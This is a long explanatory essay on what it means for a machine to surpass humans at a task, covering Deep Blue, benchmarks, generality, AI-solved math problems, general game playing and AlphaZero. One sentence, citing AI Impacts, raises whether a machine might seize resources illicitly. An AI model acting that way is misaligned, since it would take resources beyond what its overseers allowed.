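# When Can a Machine Be Said to Surpass Humans at a Task? Competing Criteria and Their Consequences

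## What a claim that a machine surpasses humans has to specify

A machine surpasses humans at a task when it does the task better than people do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made this comparison since the field began, at first mostly in board games and later in medical diagnosis, programming, mathematics and many other areas. People who agree about everything a machine did can still disagree about whether it surpassed humans, because "better" and "people" can each mean several things.

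Chess is the best-known case. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match. Many accounts treat this as the point when computers surpassed humans at chess. But the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, in their match report *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, asked whether the machine was now better than the best human player and answered "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and he lost the sixth in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder.

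Later matches gave their caution some support. Vladimir Kramnik, then a world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew 2–2 with a version of Fritz in 2003. Kramnik's loss to a program in 2006 was the last major match of this kind. The programs of 2002 and 2003 ran on ordinary commercial computers without Deep Blue's special hardware, so those draws do not establish how good Deep Blue was. Still, one could reasonably say that computers surpassed humans at chess in 1997 or in about 2006, depending on what the claim means.

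### Five things to fix

IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history site, describes the machine as the first computer to beat a reigning champion in a match at standard tournament time limits. This is narrower than the popular version of the claim because it specifies the opponent, the contest and the time limits. Any claim that a machine surpasses humans must specify the task, the reference group (the people the machine is compared with), the conditions, the measure and margin, and what counts as the machine.

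The claim has to specify the task. Beating a single chess opponent over six games, after a year of preparing for him, is a different task from playing well against all comers. Outside games, the task tested is usually even further from the task in the headline. CheXNet, a 2017 program, detected pneumonia, which is a small part of a radiologist's work. When a claim covers a set of tasks, someone has to choose the set. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this is usually the party making the claim, who can get the desired verdict by curating the benchmark. The same paper concedes that a self-chosen benchmark is no evidence that the result on it is false; the problem is how far the result can be extended beyond that benchmark.

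"Superhuman" has a definite meaning once it is taken as better than a stated group of humans, at a stated task, under stated conditions. Deep Blue was compared with one man, Kasparov. He was the obvious choice, with a rating at an all-time high, but a machine that beats the best player may still lose to someone he beats, because styles differ. Schaeffer and Plaat suggested that the positional style of Kasparov's rival Anatoly Karpov might have given the machine more trouble. CheXNet did better than three of the four radiologists with whom its developers compared it. That makes it better than the roughly 99% of people who are not radiologists, and perhaps better than most radiologists, but not better than the best of those four. The essay *Superhuman?* uses the word for a system that beats most humans, or most experts, which is far less than a chess player would mean by it. *The Relativity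 of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" provides no reference point at all, because people vary so much in education, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to leaving the group unnamed, but it seems too strong as an objection to comparing machines with people.

The conditions to specify include time, tools, cost and practice. In their 1997 match, Deep Blue and Kasparov played under the same clock, initially 40 moves in two hours, but with different tools. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the account by the machine's builders, reports that it had an opening book of about 4,000 positions compiled by hand by grandmasters, a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games, and endgame databases with results for every position with five or fewer pieces. The builders could also study Kasparov's whole career, while he had little idea what the rebuilt machine could do. Afterwards he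 complained that IBM had controlled the site and withheld printouts of the computer's analysis, and he demanded a ten-game rematch under another organizer, with ten of Deep Blue's games to study in advance. These conditions may have mattered less than they seem to. Campbell and colleagues report that none of the openings prepared specifically for Kasparov came up and that the endgame databases played no critical role. Schaeffer and Plaat add that IBM's double role as opponent and sponsor had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

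The 1997 match between Deep Blue and Kasparov was measured by match score, and Deep Blue won by one point. That margin is weak evidence of greater strength, because two equal players who draw half their games each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, under which a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half. Kasparov was rated 2820 and later estimates put Deep Blue at about 2850, which gives the machine an expected 54% of the points. By 2025 the best programs were rated near 3700 and the best human 2837, so the human could expect less than one point from a hundred games. People say "computers are better at chess" of both situations, but the claim is beyond argument only in the later one.

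A claim must also specify what counts as the machine. Deep Blue chose its own moves during play, but its chips scored positions on about 8,000 features, and its builders had created or tuned the large majority of these by hand. Its team also chose a repertoire of openings before each game and kept a small "override" book for last-minute corrections. One could describe the match as a computer beating a grandmaster, or as a team of engineers and grandmasters using a computer to beat a grandmaster. Schaeffer and Plaat leaned toward the second description and called the result a human triumph. For systems that learn, the machine could be either the learning algorithm or the trained model it produces. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, insist on separating the two. In their view, an algorithm should be compared with other algorithms, over everything it goes on to learn,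 and a model with other models that had the same training data.

### How much better, and at what price

A machine can also be better than humans to different degrees. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a scale of these degrees. *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates the steps mostly with board games.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
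|---|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Weaker than people, though capable of a surprising move | Computer chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | Computer chess around 2016 |
| Optimal | No better play is possible | Computer checkers in 2007 |

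The entry also includes a "high-human" level, meaning the level of exceptionally good people, and places computer chess there just before 1996. Deep Blue's victory therefore falls between high-human and superhuman, which roughly fits the match evidence. The example for "efficient" is the weakest, because it relies on the claim that human-computer teams had begun to lose to computers alone, which is marked in the entry as needing a citation.

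Yudkowsky's related entry, *Superintelligent*, includes the reference group and the margin in its definitions. A weakly superhuman machine beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time. A strongly superhuman machine beats every human by a significant margin. Six games against one man cannot establish that a machine is even weakly superhuman. Levels of performance also do not always come in order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimal program for it is not superhuman. In a richer game, a program might easily beat every master but occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong, so it would be superhuman but not efficient.

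All of these steps measure strength, meaning how good the results are. A system can be strong and still do badly on effort, meaning the resources the machine uses to get those results. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores roughly 64%. It did so by attempting each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. A person can solve one for about $5, roughly 600 times less.

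AI Impacts (2014), a group that studies AI forecasting, draws the same distinction between AI that is human-level "at any cost" and AI that is human-level at human cost. It considers the first relevant to how people will react to such machines and whether one might seize resources illicitly, and the second relevant to jobs and economic growth. Some definitions set a standard for both performance and cost. In expert surveys, for example, "high-level machine intelligence" requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. A deficit in effort also tends to shrink without new ideas. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a 600-fold disadvantage disappears in under five years.

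### One task or many

Deep Blue could only play chess, so any superiority it had over people was task-specific, meaning limited to one task. Task-general superiority means outperforming people across many tasks, including tasks the machine was not built for. A series of task-specific victories does not establish task-general superiority, since each may have taken a separate team years of work. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) observed in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that chess programs of Deep Blue's type do not carry over to other problems without significant human effort.

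AlphaZero, the program built by Silver and colleagues, is "general" in the sense that one method works for several tasks. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, with the same network design and almost the same settings for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that only the network's input and output layers had to change from game to game. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess cannot play shogi.

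"General" can also describe a single trained system that performs many tasks. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks. With the same fixed weights, it could play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert program's score on more than 450 of the tasks, but its breadth reduced its performance on individual ones. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did better than humans on 44. The single-game programs that had generated Gato's training data also outperformed it. Today's large language models are general in the same sense as Gato and far stronger. Genewein and colleagues regard them as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to match a typical person across the full range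 of tasks.

Generality may also belong to a collection of systems, none of which has to be general itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which many AI services, such as translation or engineering design, together cover the range of human tasks. One of these services develops new ones. If the machine is a collection, it seems only fair to compare it with a group of humans. Genewein and colleagues do this in their definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, so the human threshold would otherwise rise as technology improved.

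Which of these senses matters depends on the question. An employer who wants a task done may not care whether one system does it or twenty. Someone who asks whether a machine could cope with a problem nobody foresaw will learn little from a list of services, unless the list includes a working service that builds new ones.

People run the same senses together when they call humans general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that an average educated adult can do a wide range of things from the claim that humans can specialize in anything, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They reject both. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not hard to write. In their view, we feel general because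 we do not notice what we cannot do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Hassabis and Musk describe what a brain could learn in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues describe what people manage in a lifetime.

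"Human-level" describes how well a machine performs, while "general" describes the range of tasks it can do. A machine can be far above human level at one game, and another can do a wide range of tasks, all rather badly. A machine that matched people on a long list of tasks would be general only across that list. If Hassabis is right, one that matched people's capacity to learn would be general in a stronger sense. "Human-level" is also an odd name for any machine likely to exist. As AI Impacts points out, a system at least as good as a person at every skill would already be much better than a person at many of them when it first appeared.

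Four criteria for surpassing humans set different requirements. The first requires only that the machine get better results than people at the task, however it does so. The second is stricter and requires the machine to have learned the task from its rules alone, without human examples, human strategy or code written for that task. The third requires the machine to learn a new task from as little experience as a person needs. Under the fourth, a single victory counts for little until the machine outperforms people at most of what they do.

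## The view that winning at the task is enough

Most people who deal with a machine are affected by its results, not by how it became good at the task. A player who loses to a program on an online ladder drops the same number of rating points whether the program copied human games or never saw one. A patient benefits when a program spots a tumour, even if no radiologist would have found it the same way. An employer looks at the quality of the work and what it costs.

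Rivals feel most directly that winning is enough. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to approximate well. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She would have lost the race just the same if a rival department had finished first. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against an AI-assisted mathematics contest at Caltech, complains that AI results harm the careers of mathematicians who are proving the same theorems at the same time. That harm depends only on who finishes first, although the letter's signatories have little sympathy for the machines.

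### The case for specialists

If only results count, breadth matters less too. A hospital that buys a program to read chest scans loses nothing if the program cannot play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue further that a specialized system should usually get better results than a broad one. They appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method gains on one class of problems by making assumptions that suit it. They also argue that resources are limited and that training one network on tasks with conflicting demands can make it worse at each. Their main example is AlphaFold, a program designed and trained to predict the structure of proteins. They would not expect a system that can also fold laundry to beat AlphaFold at that task.

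The example seems stronger than the theorem. The theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern that anyone could learn, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The evidence is mixed. Gato's breadth somewhat reduced its skill at Atari games, but a single model produced OpenAI's October results, which cover most broad areas of mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that broad models like this do best by specializing internally and sending each query to a suitable part of the network. This may be right, but it doesn't help an employer choose between a broad system and a narrow one.

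Proponents of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) want it to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for broadly capable AI, as a goal. They define SAI as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and also able to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They only partly share the results-only view, because they measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They think a list of skills to test would never end. But the learning is supposed to produce specialists that beat people, and they do not care whether the specialists work as people do.

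Goldfeder and colleagues remark that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, which suggests that "better than any human" can be quite a low standard. By 2025 ratings, the best program stood about 860 points above the best human, roughly the same gap as between the best human and a decent club player. They conclude that researchers should stop treating human performance as the target. That seems right for someone building a chess program, but human performance is still the relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to give a job to a person or a machine.

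### Beating the best players

The rules of a game determine who wins, but it can take many games to show who is better. In 2015 the poker program Claudico finished a match against professionals behind in chips, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a history of such comparisons, describes the match as a statistical tie, meaning that luck could explain the difference.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides a much fuller record. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players spread their armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each sees only the squares in and next to their own territory, and both move every half second. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors by playing against itself, without human games to copy. This training method would matter to someone who requires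 a machine to learn from the rules alone, but it is irrelevant if winning is enough. The developers then entered the agent on the game's public ladder for two months, without further training.

The agent came first in all ten weekly standings, but this is less impressive than ten separate victories because a player's rating carries over from week to week. Straka and colleagues treat the standings as one continuous record. The site's displayed rating also rewards frequent play, because it is the player's estimated skill minus three times the uncertainty of the estimate, and the uncertainty shrinks as games accumulate. The developers therefore recomputed everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of the period, using six different settings. The agent came first under all six. Under the three that used Elo ratings, it led by 137 to 156 points, though the estimated chance that some other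 player rated at least as high ranged from 0.3% to 25%, and was highest when recent games counted most.

Its games against the two strongest humans are easier to interpret. The agent won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time. It won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu, who had reached the same top rating. If a player wins a fraction *p* of *n* games, an approximate 95% interval for the true win rate is

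*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Against Mithraaaa, *p* is 189/256, or 0.738, with a standard error of 0.027, so the interval runs from about 68% to 79%. Against shimatetsu, *p* is 0.64, with a standard error of 0.068, so the interval runs from about 51% to 77%.

The games against Mithraaaa clearly rule out an even match, meaning a win rate of 50%. Those against shimatetsu barely do, and only because of the formula used. An exact calculation for 32 wins in 50 games gives about 49% to 77%, which includes an even match. Straka and colleagues report a significant result (*p* = 0.032) from a one-sided test, which counts only results that favour the agent. Two equal players would produce a score at least this lopsided, in either direction, in about one in fifteen 50-game matches. The agent is probably better than shimatetsu, but I would want more than 50 games to be sure.

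The calculation also assumes that neither side improves between games. The agent never changed, but a person who plays it 256 times might improve.

Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman because of these records taken together. It would not meet Yudkowsky's definition of even a weakly superhuman machine, which has to beat most humans all of the time, because it lost 40 of its 346 games against humans rated below 80, the weakest group it faced. Some losses are unavoidable in a game with so much hidden information, and whether opponents could learn to cause them is a separate question. By results alone, the agent is the strongest player on the ladder. Its lead over Mithraaaa corresponds to about 180 Elo points, far less than the best chess programs' lead over people.

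### When people write the answer key

Many tasks have no winner and no independent way to check an answer. People decide whether a film review is favourable, for example, and testers usually treat the majority's answer as correct. A program is then marked wrong whenever it is right and the majority is not. The share of wrong labels in a test can be larger than the gap between the program's error rate and that of people. In February 2015, a Microsoft program became the first to beat the reported human error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a rate of 4.94% against 5.1% for humans. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, around 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

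*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to show that a program is more accurate than the people who labelled the data, even when the right answers are unknown. The method calculates the highest accuracy the people could have and the lowest the program could have, then compares the two.

How often annotators agree sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Suppose two annotators label 100 reviews as positive or negative and agree on 81. They agree whenever both are right, so both can be right on at most 81 reviews. If each is right with probability *a*, independently of the other, both are right with probability *a*², so *a*² is at most 0.81 and *a* is at most 0.90. The limit still holds if the annotators tend to be right about the same reviews, because that makes them agree more often. It can fail if they tend to be right about different reviews,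 for example if one understands sarcasm and the other slang.

For *K* annotators, the limit on their average accuracy is the square root of their average agreement:

*U* = √((1/*K*²) × the sum of the agreement rates over all *K*² ordered pairs).

These pairs include each annotator paired with themselves, with an agreement of 1. With three annotators and 81% agreement between any two different annotators, the average is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81)/9 = 0.873, and the limit is 93.5%. Without the self-pairs, the limit is 90% again. Xu and colleagues prove the looser limit, which includes self-pairs, but mostly use the tighter one. The two converge as the number of annotators grows, but the tighter limit is only an approximation when there are few.

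The program's minimum accuracy is its rate of agreement with the majority answer. Suppose the majority is right on 950 of 1,000 reviews, and the program agrees with it on 900 of those. On the other 50, the program gives the right answer 30 times and repeats the majority's mistake 20 times. It agrees with the majority on 920 reviews, so it scores 92%, but it is right on 930, or 93%. The score understates the program's accuracy as long as, on reviews the majority gets wrong, the program is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake.

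A program that scores 92% therefore beats annotators whose limit is 90%, but it cannot be shown by this method to beat the looser limit of 93.5%. The last step allows for chance. The probability that an agreement rate measured on *N* items is off by more than *t* in a given direction is at most exp(−2*Nt*²). Xu and colleagues split the gap between the two figures into a margin of error for each, then subtract both error probabilities from 1 to get a confidence level. With 1,000 reviews, a gap between 90% and 92% gives no confidence. With 10,000, it gives about 85% to 93%, depending on how the gap is split.

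Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results on two language tests. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to judge how favourable a piece of text is, and the task in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Test | Limit on average annotator (tighter / looser) | Best program's score | Reported confidence |
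|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 66.0% / 79.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |
| SST, two classes | 93.9% / 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SNLI | 87.9% / 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The figure of 99.99% relies on the tighter limit. With the limit that Xu and colleagues actually prove, the same formula gives about 70%. A program that learned from people's labels may have learned their common mistakes, and its score could then overstate its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held for generated pictures in which the task was to find the most common colour or shape. For other tasks, they recommend collecting a few reliably correct labels as a check. A biopsy can provide such a label for a tumour, but it is less clear what would show that most people had misjudged the tone of a sentence. Even a successful certification shows only that the program beats the average annotator, who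 may be far from the best.

### Problems that no human had solved

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean without a human answer key. Open problems also have no human score to beat. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the October results, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) tallied them. The release covers 372 problems, with full solutions to 63% and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results.

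djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, looked at the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, and counted 32 that mathematicians or machines had resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. djbinder calls AI "superhuman" at solving open problems, which raises the question of which humans it surpasses.

A problem is not necessarily significant just because no human has solved it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi, and that most of them are not worth attention. djbinder's ranking partly addresses this, since mathematicians tend to write about problems they care about. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another approach, in which a research group uses mathematicians' opinions to sort open problems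 by significance.

For a single famous problem, the reference group is everyone who has tried to solve it so far. That group is formidable, but the comparison favors the machine, which came last and could use everything the others had published. The comparison also shows only that the machine solved the problem first. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along lines people had already considered.

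The natural comparison for the 32 problems together is the usual pace of the whole profession. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half remain open after a century. At that rate, mathematicians would be expected to resolve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months. djbinder's own history implies fewer than 0.5. The recent pace is therefore about 70 to 90 times faster. AI Impacts warns that its estimate is probably biased, since people remember some conjectures and forget others, but only an enormous bias could explain a difference this large. The machines also did not mainly look for counterexamples, which might be easier to find by brute search. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's results, and djbinder found that they made up a smaller share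 of AI results than of human ones.

The comparison should also include the failures. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, which means it fully solved about 6% of them. On most of the rest, it did no better than the mathematicians who had failed before it. Still, no individual could have solved over 200 open problems across most of mathematics, let alone for $100 to $1,000 each, which is Leech and colleagues' very rough estimate of the model's computing cost.

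Someone who judges by results also has to decide which result matters. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs, and Moshkovitz found the proof she cared about most impossible to read without AI help. The open letter against the Caltech contest says that mathematicians also explain their methods and train their successors. The machines are well ahead of the profession's earlier pace at finding out which statements are true, but a count of solved problems does not measure how well they help people understand why those statements are true.

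### Who deserves the credit

The main objection to judging by results is that the achievement may belong to the people behind the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat took this view of Deep Blue. In mathematics, credit may also belong to the people whose earlier work the machine used. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, use a technique of his and two papers that developed it. On this view, the machine is a tool with which some humans outdid others, and saying that it surpassed humans makes no more sense than saying that a telescope did.

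Those who judge by results can accept most of this. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue regardless of who deserved the credit, and none of its builders could have beaten him without the machine. A machine can even outperform the people it copies. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who found that simple statistical models trained to imitate experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts. Human achievements also depend on other people's work. Sauer himself calls the solutions that use his technique "deeply creative", and a mathematician who had found them would have received the credit despite using that technique.

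The reply is weaker when people help during the task. djbinder credits the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, working with the company's internal models. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one solution because an author said it would be practically impossible to sharply separate the human and machine contributions. Most of OpenAI's results are easier to classify, because the company says that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Where the work was shared, the result shows that people with the machine outperformed people without it. That may be enough for an employer who wants the work done, but not for one who plans to replace the people with the machine.

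Whether the credit for a machine's skill belongs to the machine or its engineers also matters for predicting how well it will do at a new task. A program built on engineers' knowledge of one game, as Deep Blue was, may be no use for another. A program that worked out for itself how to win may have used a method that also works on other tasks. The two programs could have identical records, so their records alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

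## The view that a machine must learn the task from its rules alone

One way to tell two such programs apart is to give them a game their engineers have never seen. Deep Blue could not have made a legal move in checkers. A program that takes the rules of checkers, works out how to play well and then beats people has done something its engineers did not do for it. Under the rules-only criterion, a machine must learn to beat people at a task when given only the rules and no programming specific to that task.

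The computer scientist Barney Pell developed this idea in the early 1990s. In 1992 he proposed Metagame, a contest in which programs would play games that nobody had seen before the contest. Another program would generate the games, beginning with a large family of chess variants, so that contestants could not prepare for any particular game. Pell complained that with ordinary game programs, the researcher did most of the analysis rather than the program. His own program, Metagamer, could play both known and newly generated chess-like games without human help.

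Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford University who helped to start an annual competition of this kind in 2005, has the same worry. IEEE Spectrum quotes him asking whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. Deep Blue's judgement of a position came largely from its builders. But when a program plays well at a game its builders never saw, they cannot have analysed the game for it.

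### How general game playing works

A general game player is a program that accepts the rules of any game within some broad class and then plays without human help. In Genesereth's competition, the rules come in Game Description Language (GDL), a notation based on logic. Three of the rules of tic-tac-toe look roughly like this:

```
(<= (legal ?player (mark ?row ?col))
    (true (cell ?row ?col blank))
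    (true (control ?player)))

(<= (next (cell ?row ?col x))
    (does white (mark ?row ?col)))

(<= (goal white 100)
    (line x))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if", and a word that starts with a question mark stands for anything that fits. A player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. A cell contains an x in the next position if White has just marked it. White scores 100 points if there is a line of x's. Further rules define a line, pass the turn and end the game. Only a few words, such as "legal", "next" and "goal", have a fixed meaning. Whoever writes the game chooses the rest, and could replace "cell" with any unused word throughout without changing the game.

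According to IEEE Spectrum, four pages of such rules are enough for chess. They contain no advice on how to play well. The rules of tic-tac-toe, for example, do not state that the centre square is useful or that a player who makes two threats at once will win.

At the start of a match, a central server sends each program the rules, the side it will play and two time limits. Each program has a start clock of five or ten minutes to study the rules, then a play clock of one minute for each move. The server does not reveal the name of the game or the opponents' identities. If a program runs out of time, the server picks a legal move for it.

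Because the rules are complete, the program can simulate the game. In tic-tac-toe it can search every line of play to the end. In chess it has to stop early and estimate who is ahead, using a method that Deep Blue's builders designed by hand. A general player needs a method that works for games its builders know nothing about. IEEE Spectrum describes three generations of attempts. The earliest programs rated positions higher when they had many moves and their opponents had few. From 2007, programs used Monte Carlo search, which plays random continuations of possible moves and checks which moves lead to more wins. Later champions used the start clock to process the rules more thoroughly, so they could search faster during play.

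People wrote the strategic advice "keep your options open" into the early programs. The criterion permits this because the advice is not about any particular game.

The competition has also included "Carbon versus Silicon" matches between people and programs. IEEE Spectrum reports that the programs struggled to beat humans in 2005 and that humans had not won again by early 2015. This is the most direct evidence that machines have met the criterion, but it is limited because the report includes no scores and does not describe the human players. If the games were new to them too, as the format suggests, the programs beat beginners, who had little time to think. Beginners are a much weaker reference group than the one Kasparov represented in 1997, although they may be the right one for an unfamiliar game, since nobody is an expert at it yet.

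### Degrees of freedom from programming

Machines differ in how much of their knowledge of a task comes from people. The table lists the main possibilities, roughly from most human help to least.

| What people supply | Example | What the machine has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy written by hand | Deep Blue (1997) | Which moves lead to positions its builders consider good |
| Records of human games | AlphaGo (2016) | How to improve on human play |
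| Rules written into the program, then self-play | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero (2017) | All of the strategy |
| No rules for planning ahead, only the chance to play | MuZero (2019) | The strategy and the effects of each move |
| Formal rules, unseen until the match | General game players (since 2005) | The strategy, for a game its builders did not know |
| Rules in ordinary language, unseen until the match | A language model handed a rulebook | What the rules mean, and then the strategy |

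DeepMind built all four of the programs in the middle of the table. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that AlphaGo had first studied millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games. A supporter of the rules-only criterion could therefore say that AlphaGo had learned its skill from people and then refined it. That objection does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017. It studied no human games, started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The result shows that a program could do without human games, but it does not measure how much those games had contributed to AlphaGo's skill, because DeepMind had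 changed other parts of the program as well.

### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. It combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v* that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. The network's settings are random at first, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps.

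1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations, which follow possible lines of play from the current position. They favour moves that the network rates highly, moves that have turned out well so far and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried.
2. It works out what share of the simulations went to each move. If 600 of the 800 went to one move, that move's share, *π*, is 0.75. During training, it chooses its move at random in proportion to these shares, so that it sees a variety of positions.
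3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, *z*.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that *v* comes closer to *z*, and *p* comes closer to *π*. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment reduces this quantity, summed over the moves in a position:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 for a player who went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term gets smaller as the network gives more probability to the moves that the search preferred. The last term slightly penalizes large values of the network's settings, *θ*, which helps to stop the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

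The method works because a search that looks ahead usually chooses better moves than the network does without searching. The network learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search better, and this cycle repeats without a person having to say which moves are good.

Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than two hours, and it needed eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. These times are short because 5,000 specialized processors generated games in parallel. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games, with a minute for each move.

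| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero's opponents were all programs, and Silver and colleagues call it superhuman because it beat programs that were already stronger than people. The inference is safe in chess, where programs were far stronger than people by 2017. It is less secure in shogi, where the best programs had only recently begun to defeat human champions.

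AlphaZero's own games are better evidence that it learned strategy people also know. During training, it found and regularly played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings, although nobody had shown it any of them. It also searched only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its success did not come from looking at more positions.

### What the builders still decided

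AlphaZero started with some knowledge supplied by people. Its search used the rules of each game to list legal moves, update the board and recognize the end of a game. Silver and colleagues also designed how each game was encoded for the network. A chess position becomes a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. Some grids mark where each type of piece stands now and where it stood over the previous moves, and others record castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. The network outputs 73 such grids, enough to describe 4,672 possible moves. The researchers also chose a maximum game length and adjusted random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

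*Learning to Play* treats these hand-designed inputs and outputs as a reason to call AlphaZero less general than a general game player. That seems right, but they differ greatly from Deep Blue's hand-made features, because the grids encode the rules and the state of the board, not assessments of who is winning. The exact design does not seem to have mattered much. When Silver and colleagues replaced the output grids with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

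If someone had changed the rules of chess on the morning of the match, AlphaZero would have had to train again to adapt, while a general game player would have read the new rules.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, went further and removed the rules from the search. Their program, MuZero, converts the current position into a set of numbers called a hidden state. It learns to predict how each possible move would change the hidden state, and which moves are good and what result is likely from each state. It searches through these predicted states instead of real board positions. A hidden state need not resemble a board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games, on which its median score,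 adjusted for what random play would score, was about 20 times that of human testers.

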